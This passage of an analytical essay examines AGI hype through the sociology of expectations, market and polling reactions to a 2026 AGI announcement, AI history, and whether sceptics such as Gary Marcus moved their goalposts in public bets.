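The process begins when someone describes what a technology will do. An investor pays for the work, so the developer owes results. A supplier builds a factory for the parts the developer will need, and then has its own reason to want the project to succeed. Rivals start similar projects for fear of being late. Eventually people plan around the technology as if it were certain to arrive, though nobody has shown that it works.

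Nerlich (2017) explains that sociologists call such expectations "performative" because stating them prompts actions, such as investments, that help bring about the expected future. She quotes an early article by van Lente and colleagues on the "mutually binding obligations and agendas" that expectations create. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, add that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors have to keep paying for something nobody has shown to be useful. By 2006 the subject was established enough for a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, by Borup, Brown and colleagues, including van Lente.

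A performative promise can also be accurate. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. Chip companies came to use the prediction as a timetable because each assumed its rivals would keep to it. This is partly why the prediction held for decades.

AGI fits much of this description. Anthropic's commitments to spend money on computing, for example, are obligations of this kind. But the theory does not predict whether AI will become useful enough to justify them.

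### Deep hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies these ideas to AGI. He defines deep hype as a long-term pattern of promises to transform civilisation that are too distant and vague for anyone to check now. Ordinary hype grows around a product and fades when the product disappoints, but deep hype never quite reaches that point, so it keeps attracting money and attention.

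He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going. Four concern what AGI is, what it would be used for, when it will come and what it would be worth. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, international relations, human survival and ethics. In his account, developers and investors fill these gaps with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined technologies that people take seriously because they come with the authority of science. He includes both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction. In *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, Audétat similarly asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media.

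Belsunces Gonçalves describes the paper as theoretical, and it interprets statements by prominent people without measuring their effects. His main evidence that the promises worked is the funding round of up to $40 billion that OpenAI announced in spring 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion. But ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, so investors may have been paying for the existing business. Safe Superintelligence is a better example because it had no product to sell.

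He writes that developers' shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he does not check this by comparing the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. He also gets an important sequence wrong, saying that a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development came six days after a US Senate hearing in May 2023. The letter came out that March.

The argument also depends on his view that AGI is "not technically feasible". Many researchers in 2025 held the weaker view that the methods of the time would not produce it. If AGI is feasible, much of what he calls fiction is forecasting, though some of it is bad forecasting. His account of vagueness is more persuasive. Nobody can check Altman's prediction of superintelligence in a "few thousand days" until the 2030s, whereas his target of an AI research intern had a specific date, September 2026.

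### What investors did after Huang's announcement

Investors lose money if they are wrong, so their trades can be better evidence of what they expect than their public statements. On Sunday, 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. When American markets reopened on Tuesday after a public holiday, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%, and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%.

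Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that investors were responding to Astra. He thought the model had put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year, and that investors therefore bought shares in the companies that depend most on OpenAI. He also thought traders sold Nvidia shares to raise money for those purchases because Nvidia was already so large.

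If Luria is right, investors cared about the model, not whether Huang called it AGI. Alternatively, they might have disbelieved Huang or already expected AGI. We can't tell from one day of trading which explanation is right, especially as CoreWeave's shares had been low because of worries about its debt. Huang's earlier announcement, on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, was not tied to a model launch. Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% after it, an ordinary daily movement.

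The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide to beliefs about AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies, and competition between them could keep profits low even if their models were extraordinary. He prefers real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. A simple version of the theory is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of an extreme outcome + γ × expected growth

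Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. The "extreme outcome" is either human extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Either would make saving pointless, so expecting either one also raises interest rates. Uncertainty about the future lowers them, because it makes people save more.

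Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real interest rates. If investors believed developers who talk about growth of 10% a year, real rates would be close to 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres, but they remain far below 10% and barely moved when Astra was released.

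### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how interest rates moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they found that long-term yields on US government bonds, the annual returns buyers get by holding them, fell by about 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks.

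Yields change for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce a similar result. They repeated the calculation 5,000 times using random trading days from the same years. They also sorted the releases by how the median forecast changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users predict when a general AI will arrive. The forecast moved earlier around the dates of 17 releases and later around the dates of the other 13.

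The p-values below are the probabilities of a change at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields. The researchers adjusted them because they tested many bonds.

| Releases | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 where the AGI forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 where the AGI forecast moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

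The fall in yields is therefore fairly convincing for releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner, and absent for the others. Andrews and Farboodi still found a fall when they left out any one, two or three releases. At long maturities, it also stood out from yield changes around Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences or economic announcements. A stricter test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results.

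The fall in yields is surprising because, in theory, expecting either rapid growth or extinction should raise them. With γ set at 2, the average fall would mean that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Halperin interprets the result as a sign that new models disappointed investors on average. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that yields fell most when forecasters were moving their predicted dates for AGI earlier.

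Other explanations don't assume that people were disappointed. If the profits from AI go mainly to shareholders, the people who buy safe bonds may expect to be worse off even as the economy grows. Wealthy shareholders may save much of their gains and put some into bonds. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right. They found no clear pattern in Nvidia's share price or in the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

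Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, casts doubt on the overall effect. He studied 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the average over all releases was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. Andrews and Farboodi did find such a difference in their later, somewhat different sample, and say that their results hold when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models.

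Björkegren also points out that the original estimate was large. Andrews and Farboodi's first version covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, and implied that the releases had together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged about 4.25%. He warns that all these results come from little data, and that something else may have moved yields around the release dates.

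The studies offer some evidence that investors change their expectations when a new model comes out, but neither tests an announcement of AGI. Investors can try a new model as well as read its publicity, and bond yields can't show which of these changed their expectations.

### What the public believes

In September 2026, about three weeks after Huang's post, the polling organisation AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

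Most people already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the announcements. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for February, and YouGov (2026) found a higher one in May.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov | May | 71% | 2% |
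| AP-NORC | September | 64% | 8% |

These figures do not show a trend, because each pollster asked a different question. AP-NORC, for instance, asked about AI in the United States, and Pew recorded 16% of people as not sure. Polls that repeat the same questions are more useful for finding a trend. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that Pew found growing worry about the speed of AI over the year. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar change in September.

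In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys about AI to see how much the wording mattered. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, though fewer people reported a positive view when a survey offered a middle answer. In Pew's survey, which offered one, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

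The polls can't show that the developers' announcements caused this mood. Much else happened in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face in July. Many respondents may never have heard that anyone had announced AGI, and someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about jobs or schools without expecting AGI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that a slight majority already said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

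Questions about growth come closer to measuring what people expect of AGI. Halperin helped run a survey of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers. He told Roytburg that most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. That would be a large gain for one technology, but far smaller than the gains developers talk about.

A survey experiment could measure the effect of an announcement directly. Researchers would randomly assign half of the participants to read that a company had achieved AGI, and the other half to read a plain description of the same model's abilities. If the first group expected faster growth or earlier job losses than the second, the word AGI would have caused the difference.

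### The perceptron and the Lighthill report

Several promises in the history of AI have ended in disappointment. In July 1958 the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a simple network of artificial neurons designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and run as a program on a room-sized IBM computer. After about fifty attempts, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

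In a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not learn certain basic tasks, such as telling whether all the parts of a shape are connected. Many accounts blame the book for the decline of research on neural networks in the 1970s, though the computers of the time were also far too slow to train large ones.

Researchers who favoured other methods made bold promises too. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Britain's Science Research Council later asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. He concluded in his 1973 report that no part of it had produced the major impact researchers had promised.

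Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". The number of possibilities a program has to search grows so quickly with the size of a problem that methods which worked on toy examples failed on realistic ones. The criticism was sound for the programs of the time, and he could have made it even if nobody had promised anything. But because of the forecasts, he could also judge the field by a standard it was certain to miss. British funding for AI then shrank, and research continued at only a few universities.

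People had come to treat the promises as requirements, much as van Lente would later describe. But the disappointment was a poor predictor of long-term progress. A computer did beat the world chess champion, about thirty years later than predicted. Today's leading models are neural networks that descend from ideas like Rosenblatt's, and they can talk, see and write.

In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Melanie Mitchell discuss why experts keep overestimating AI. Narayanan thinks AI researchers often pick a benchmark that captures a small part of a job, watch the scores rise and conclude that the whole job will soon disappear. His example is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that radiologists were about to become obsolete. Mitchell describes the "expert systems" of the 1980s, for which engineers interviewed doctors and other professionals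 and turned their answers into rules. The systems fell short because much of what professionals know is hard to put into words.

Mitchell said in the same 2025 conversation that conditions resembled those that had led to past "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. Investment was huge, and companies such as OpenAI were not making sustainable profits. By late 2026 no such collapse had occurred, although developers' spending commitments still far exceeded their income.

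### Why GPT-5 looked like a failure

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after a build-up that raised expectations few products could have met. Altman had said that AGI might arrive that year. The night before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*. At the launch, he compared using the model to talking to an expert with a PhD in any subject.

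The launch of GPT-5 went badly. The software that chose how much reasoning to use on each question failed on the first day, which made the model seem less capable than it was. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o, an older model whose personality many users liked, and had to bring it back for paying customers. Critics soon found simple mathematics questions and altered riddles that GPT-5 got wrong.

GPT-5's measured ability looked close to the existing trend. METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its estimate was about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released nearly four months later. METR had earlier found that this length doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, GPT-5 would have been expected to reach about 2 hours 10 minutes.

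The research group Epoch AI also attributed the disappointment partly to the timing of releases. OpenAI had released few major updates between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so people noticed one large improvement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released several, including o1 and o3. GPT-5 was far better than the original GPT-4, but most users compared it with models only a few months old.

Gary Marcus argued in The New York Times that the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence was breaking. He wrote that Altman had implied GPT-5 could amount to AGI, and that governments should rethink policies based on inflated expectations. Altman had encouraged such hopes but had not said GPT-5 would be AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further than Marcus and said the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong".

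Marcus and other critics were right that GPT-5 was not AGI, but their suggestion that progress was slowing down proved much less accurate. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 came thirteen months later, and the mathematical proofs soon followed. Whether AGI was imminent in August 2025 still depends on the definition, but Krishnan had no good reason to treat the question as settled. When a model falls short of its publicity, that is evidence that the publicity was exaggerated, but much weaker evidence about what developers will be able to build two or three years later.

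The episode partly supports the idea of deep hype, since investors kept funding the next model even though GPT-5 disappointed people. But investors would also have kept funding it if they had ignored the publicity and seen that AI was still improving at the usual rate.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Critics also object that AGI takes attention away from what AI is already doing. Belsunces Gonçalves says that it displaces concerns such as biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trap called "generality debt", in which researchers rely on the promise that a system will be able to do anything, and so put off deciding what it should do and for whom. These decisions get harder the longer researchers postpone them. The paper also argues that the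 term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement among researchers who want quite different things from AI.

Generality debt is a risk for a laboratory that has to choose what to build and test. The polls fit poorly with the broader claim that AGI crowds out other worries. Park reports that concern about AI's effects on the environment and education rose in 2026, while developers were constantly talking about AGI, and that young adults drove the increase. According to Labow, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control.

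Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms throughout. The experiments tested warnings, not announcements of AGI, and measured only public opinion. Officials and researchers have limited budgets and working hours, so a new priority may still displace an old one for them.

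People who warn about AGI reply that preparation takes time. A government that waits until a dangerous system exists will have nobody trained to test it. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, when many of the abilities it was meant to study were still hypothetical. Three years later it had the staff and the simulated networks to check how well Astra could carry out cyberattacks.

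Exaggerated promises make preparing for AGI harder to defend. Krishnan used one disappointing product to dismiss the possibility of near-term AGI, and officials who agreed with him would have had little reason to prepare for it. This is less of a problem for warnings about a particular ability, such as breaking into a company's network, because officials can test for that ability without first agreeing on what AGI is.

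## Have sceptics moved their goalposts?

Enthusiasts complain that people like Gary Marcus dismiss whatever a machine has just done and ask for something harder. The complaint is fair only if the sceptic asked for one thing, got it and then asked for another. Several well-known sceptics have left a clear enough record to check this, and the oldest part concerns chess.

### Dreyfus and Hofstadter on chess

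The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI forecasts in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Seven years earlier, Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the best-known programs. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, and AI researchers greatly enjoyed his defeat. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers couldn't improve.

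In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus argued that a good chess player sees the position as a whole and "zeroes in" on the part that matters, while a program "counts out" one sequence of moves after another and soon has too many to examine. He doubted that counting out could produce masterly chess. IBM's Deep Blue showed in 1997 that it could, by examining around 200 million positions a second.

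Dreyfus was therefore wrong about what chess requires. But he had never offered chess as proof of intelligence, so he could refuse to call Deep Blue intelligent without contradicting himself. After the match he said that chess, unlike everyday life, is a closed world with fixed rules, a distinction he had already drawn in his book.

Douglas Hofstadter's case is more awkward. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. By that standard, beating everyone at chess would be enough to show general intelligence. After Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

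Hofstadter published a sufficient criterion and later dropped it because of a result, so an accuser could say that his case meets every condition for moving the goalposts. But Deep Blue disproved the assumption behind his criterion, and he admitted his mistake to a reporter instead of pretending that he had always thought chess was trivial.

Hofstadter later came to rate AI more highly, and few prominent sceptics have given up so much of their position in public. In June 2022 he described in The Economist how he and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. GPT-3 answered "October 2016". Hofstadter concluded that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. A year later, on the podcast *Game Thinking*, he said that recent progress had shaken his deepest beliefs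 and that AI might soon leave human intelligence far behind.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing offered his test as a sufficient but not necessary condition for machine thinking, accepting that a machine might think and still fail to pass for a person. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

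Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the best-known modern version of the Turing test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a "persona" prompt to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

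| System | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

A score of 50% would mean that interrogators were guessing. With its persona, GPT-4.5 scored well above that, so interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the actual human. Without the persona, they could usually tell it was a machine, but it still fooled them more often than the 30% in Turing's prediction. The pass therefore depended partly on the persona instructions that Jones and Bergen wrote.

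Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur and sceptic, bet Ray Kurzweil in 2002 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules require three judges to each interview every candidate for two hours. Five minutes of chat with students doesn't meet those terms, which Kapor agreed to more than twenty years before GPT-4.5 existed.

Marcus also rejected the test early. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London. Marcus responded in The New Yorker with a proposal for a "comprehension challenge", in which a machine would watch an unfamiliar programme and answer questions about it. When a 2026 essay in Nature cited the Turing test as evidence that AGI had arrived, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote a reply. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* used Goostman as its example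 of a program that passed by exploiting gullible judges. Goostman was much cruder than GPT-4.5, but Marcus had made the same objection twelve years earlier.

There probably are people who once said the Turing test would convince them and now say it proves nothing. Enthusiasts rarely name one.

### LeCun on what text can teach

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn some obvious physical facts. His example was that an object resting on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. LeCun said no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it.

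ChatGPT came out that November and could answer questions of this kind, and GPT-4 answered them easily. The models also gave correct answers about other objects and surfaces, so they probably weren't just repeating online discussions of LeCun's example from their training data. Evidently, text contains more information about the physical world than LeCun thought.

He kept his general view. On the same podcast in March 2024, he argued that a four-year-old has taken in far more data through the eyes than the largest language models have from text, and that such models won't reach human-level intelligence on their own. He has since left Meta to build systems that learn from video and other sensory data.

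The psychologist Steven Pinker separates the scientific question of whether people think the way language models do from the engineering question of whether making such models bigger is the way to better AI. LeCun's example addressed the engineering question. He never said that a model which understood tables would be AGI, so he did not move his goalposts by remaining unconvinced. But he had said "never" about a specific ability and was wrong within a year. His newer argument about the amount of data is safer for him because it is harder to refute with a single example, but that also makes it less useful to others.

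### The image-generator bet

Early image generators often mixed up the parts of a complicated request. Asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, they might give the woman the key. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that the problem would disappear as models grew. Vitor doubted that scale would be enough.

They agreed on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. A model would get ten attempts at each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, some model got every detail right in at least one picture for three of the five prompts.

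That September, Alexander announced that he had won in three months, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen's operators did not let it depict people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots, which Vitor had not agreed to. Readers also argued over details, such as whether a bell was on a llama's tail. Surge AI, a company that supplies human raters, had people check the pictures and concluded that Alexander had not yet won. Marcus also wrote an article disputing the result. Alexander withdrew his claim and apologised for declaring victory too soon.

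OpenAI's GPT-4o then produced convincing pictures for the prompts in spring 2025, just before the deadline. Vitor conceded.

Alexander, the optimist, had been right about where the technology was heading, but he was also the only one who tried to change the terms, by making them easier to meet. Vitor kept to the terms he had signed and paid when a model met them. The bet worked because both men had written down the prompts, the number of attempts and the date.

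### Marcus's challenge to Musk

Marcus has put more on record than any other sceptic, which gives his critics more to work with. In May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him a $100,000 bet. He defined AGI as intelligence which is "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". To make that testable, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

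- watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed three. Other people soon joined in and raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not answered when Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) took the challenge to a wider audience in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. According to that article, an AI "would have to clear at least three" of the five tasks to count as AGI, so Marcus meant three passes as a necessary criterion. Since three would also have won Musk the bet, Marcus could hardly have kept denying AGI afterwards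 without embarrassment.

Marcus changed the terms of his challenge once. In June 2024, two years after issuing it, he added that a single system had to pass all three tasks, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". He marked and dated the addition. The requirement follows from what he wrote in 2022 about the "general" in AGI, and no system had passed three tasks when he added it, but it makes the challenge harder than the original wording did.

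Around the time of the Musk letter, Alexander raised a different complaint. He found that GPT-3 could answer many of the questions Marcus had used to show the limits of GPT-2, and that Marcus had by then moved on to questions GPT-3 got wrong. Marcus replied that the individual questions had only illustrated a deeper unreliability, which the newer model shared. By that account, he never promised that any particular correct answer would satisfy him. But if each failure is evidence for his theory, each failure that a newer model fixes must be at least slight evidence against it, and Marcus has been much quicker to publicise the failures than the fixes.

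### The bet with Miles Brundage

In December 2024 Marcus found someone willing to bet with him, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, where he had advised on readiness for AGI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Brundage accepted these odds to show how confident he was.

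A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the bet. The systems that do the tasks don't have to be identical, but they can't be ten unrelated ones. The judges are to consider what is feasible with modest resources, which the bet suggests means about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

Both men agreed that eight passes would be "strong evidence" of generality. That makes eight passes close to a sufficient criterion, but it doesn't establish what a failure would mean. By their own description, four tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need experts and four "push to the limits of the most proficient humans". A system that could do everything an ordinary adult or an expert can do would therefore pass only six. To reach eight, it would also have to pass two of the hardest four, which include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries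 worthy of a Nobel.

The verdicts below show how the tasks stood in December 2026. They are provisional because the judges have until after the deadline to rule. "Disputed" means that AI has shown much of the ability but a reasonable judge could still withhold a pass.

| Task | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an unseen film, including twists and jokes | Disputed | Models can process film-length video, but the task allows no invented details |
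| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | Disputed | Models can read a whole novel at once, but the answers must be reliable about what the text only implies |
| 3. Write obituaries of New York Times quality | Disputed | The prose is fluent, but models still make up facts |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Disputed | GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games faster than people, but they were small and turn-based |
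| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Disputed | Software can look up every citation, but lawyers have repeatedly filed AI-written briefs with fake ones |
| 6. Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Disputed | Length is no longer an obstacle, but "bug-free" is |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Not met | No known AI-written book is in that class |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not met | No known AI-written screenplay is in that class |
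| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Met | AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics |
| 10. Convert mathematical proofs into checkable form | Disputed | AI has done this for very hard proofs, but the bet asks for 20 out of 20 |

The solution of a Millennium Prize problem surely has the Nobel-level calibre that the bet's ninth task requires, though a sceptical judge could object that there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics. Cost is a better objection. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, so it would have exceeded $1 million if each agent cost more than about $1.14 an hour. But other discoveries needed less, such as Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, which came from a single model, and the judges are to consider what will be affordable by the end of 2027.

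The tenth task comes closest to changing from disputed to met. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), OpenAI used Astra to formalise its Navier–Stokes proof, which a more capable internal model had found. Marcus and Brundage had softened this task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, limiting it to proofs that rely on results in formal libraries or close to them. They also made another task stricter by clarifying that the obituaries had to match those in The New York Times for length and quality.

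Evidence on the fourth task is mixed. Astra's play in ARC Prize's games looks very much like mastering the basics. But two months before Astra came out, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark built on a complex board game, and the first results suggested that AI struggled to learn from experience. A fair test would run Astra on many commercial games, including fast ones.

Most of the disputed tasks remain open because systems don't perform them reliably enough. Suppose a system converts 95% of proofs correctly. Its chance of getting 20 out of 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it would probably fail the bet's test. At 99%, its chance would be about 82%. Enthusiasts and sceptics can look at the same 19 correct proofs out of 20 and disagree about whether the task is done.

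The bet's coding task requires more reliability than people have. Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* puts the industry average for finished software at about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines. A typical human-written program of 10,000 lines would therefore contain about 10 to 250 bugs and fail the task.

With the books and screenplays out of reach, Brundage would need AI to complete every other task. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a separate question about Marcus's 2022 list, linked from the same page, forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of the five tasks before 2030. Forecasters expected Marcus to win the newer bet and to be proved wrong on the older challenge, which is a good indication of how much harder the ten tasks are.

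### The charge of September 2026

Marcus's first response to Astra was warmer than his reputation suggests. gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes him calling the model impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He also said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, that the key question was how robust the new ability was, and that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He wrote this before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, so it doesn't show how he would judge the ninth task now. His assessment of the ten tasks was consistent with his forecast, recorded in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would do more than four of them by the end of 2025.

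Days later, Marcus pointed to the same ten tasks in response to Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused him of moving the goalposts. It noted that he had helped develop a published definition of AGI and said he had then "shifted the debate" to ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

Forrester is right that the ten tasks set a higher bar than *A Definition of AGI*, which Marcus co-wrote with many others. That paper takes a well-educated adult as its standard, and few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus and Brundage also say they drew their tasks partly from an earlier list meant for AI on a par with leading humans.

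However, it has the order wrong. Marcus signed the bet in December 2024, ten months before the definition came out and twenty months before Astra, so he cannot have made up the harder tasks to avoid conceding that Astra was AGI. He also did not need them to conclude that it was not AGI, because the definition he co-wrote includes long-term memory, and Forrester concedes that what Astra learns "dies with the run".

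The stronger objection is that Marcus may have treated the tasks as a minimum requirement for AGI. He and Brundage had presented eight passes as strong evidence for AGI, but they did not say that a system with fewer passes can't be AGI. If Marcus meant in September that Astra fell short because it had not done the ten tasks, he was applying a standard by which almost no human being is generally intelligent. If he only meant that Huang should have offered evidence of that kind, he was consistent.

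Marcus's general defence predates Forrester's accusation. In early 2025 he wrote in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that other people had moved their goalposts but he had not. He said he had arrived at his definition in May 2023 and would be satisfied when AI met it "and not until". His case is stronger than he claimed, because the same wording appears in his 2022 letter to Musk. Shane Legg, who helped bring the term AGI into use, said at the time that he was happy with that definition.

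So the definition has stayed the same for more than four years. But "comparable to (or beyond) human" can be read in different ways, and Marcus has tended to read it strictly. In 2023 Legg described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and Marcus accused him of lowering the bar. Marcus argued that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, and that no AGI "worth its salt" would get long multiplication wrong. That is a sensible standard for a product but an odd reading of "comparable to human intelligence", since people get long multiplication wrong all the time. The charge against Legg is also weak, because he had approved of someone else's broad definition and then gave a narrower one that doesn't obviously contradict it.

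Marcus can also avoid conceding by pointing to how an AI works rather than how well it performs. He has long argued that language models need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he predicted that language models would probably never deliver the promised revolution, though AGI could. When Astra turned out to build symbolic models of the games it played, he called this "extraordinarily vindicating". It may have been, but he said in the same post that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how Astra worked. Unless he says in advance what would count as a plain language model, he can credit any success to the symbols and blame any failure on the language model.

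His 2026 reply in Nature will need revising as well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's solutions to some of the Erdős problems partly on the grounds that a problem can stay open because it is obscure rather than difficult. That objection does not apply to Navier–Stokes. Their other argument, that success on particular tasks doesn't establish general intelligence, does not depend on how hard the problems were.

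### Several sceptics, several tests

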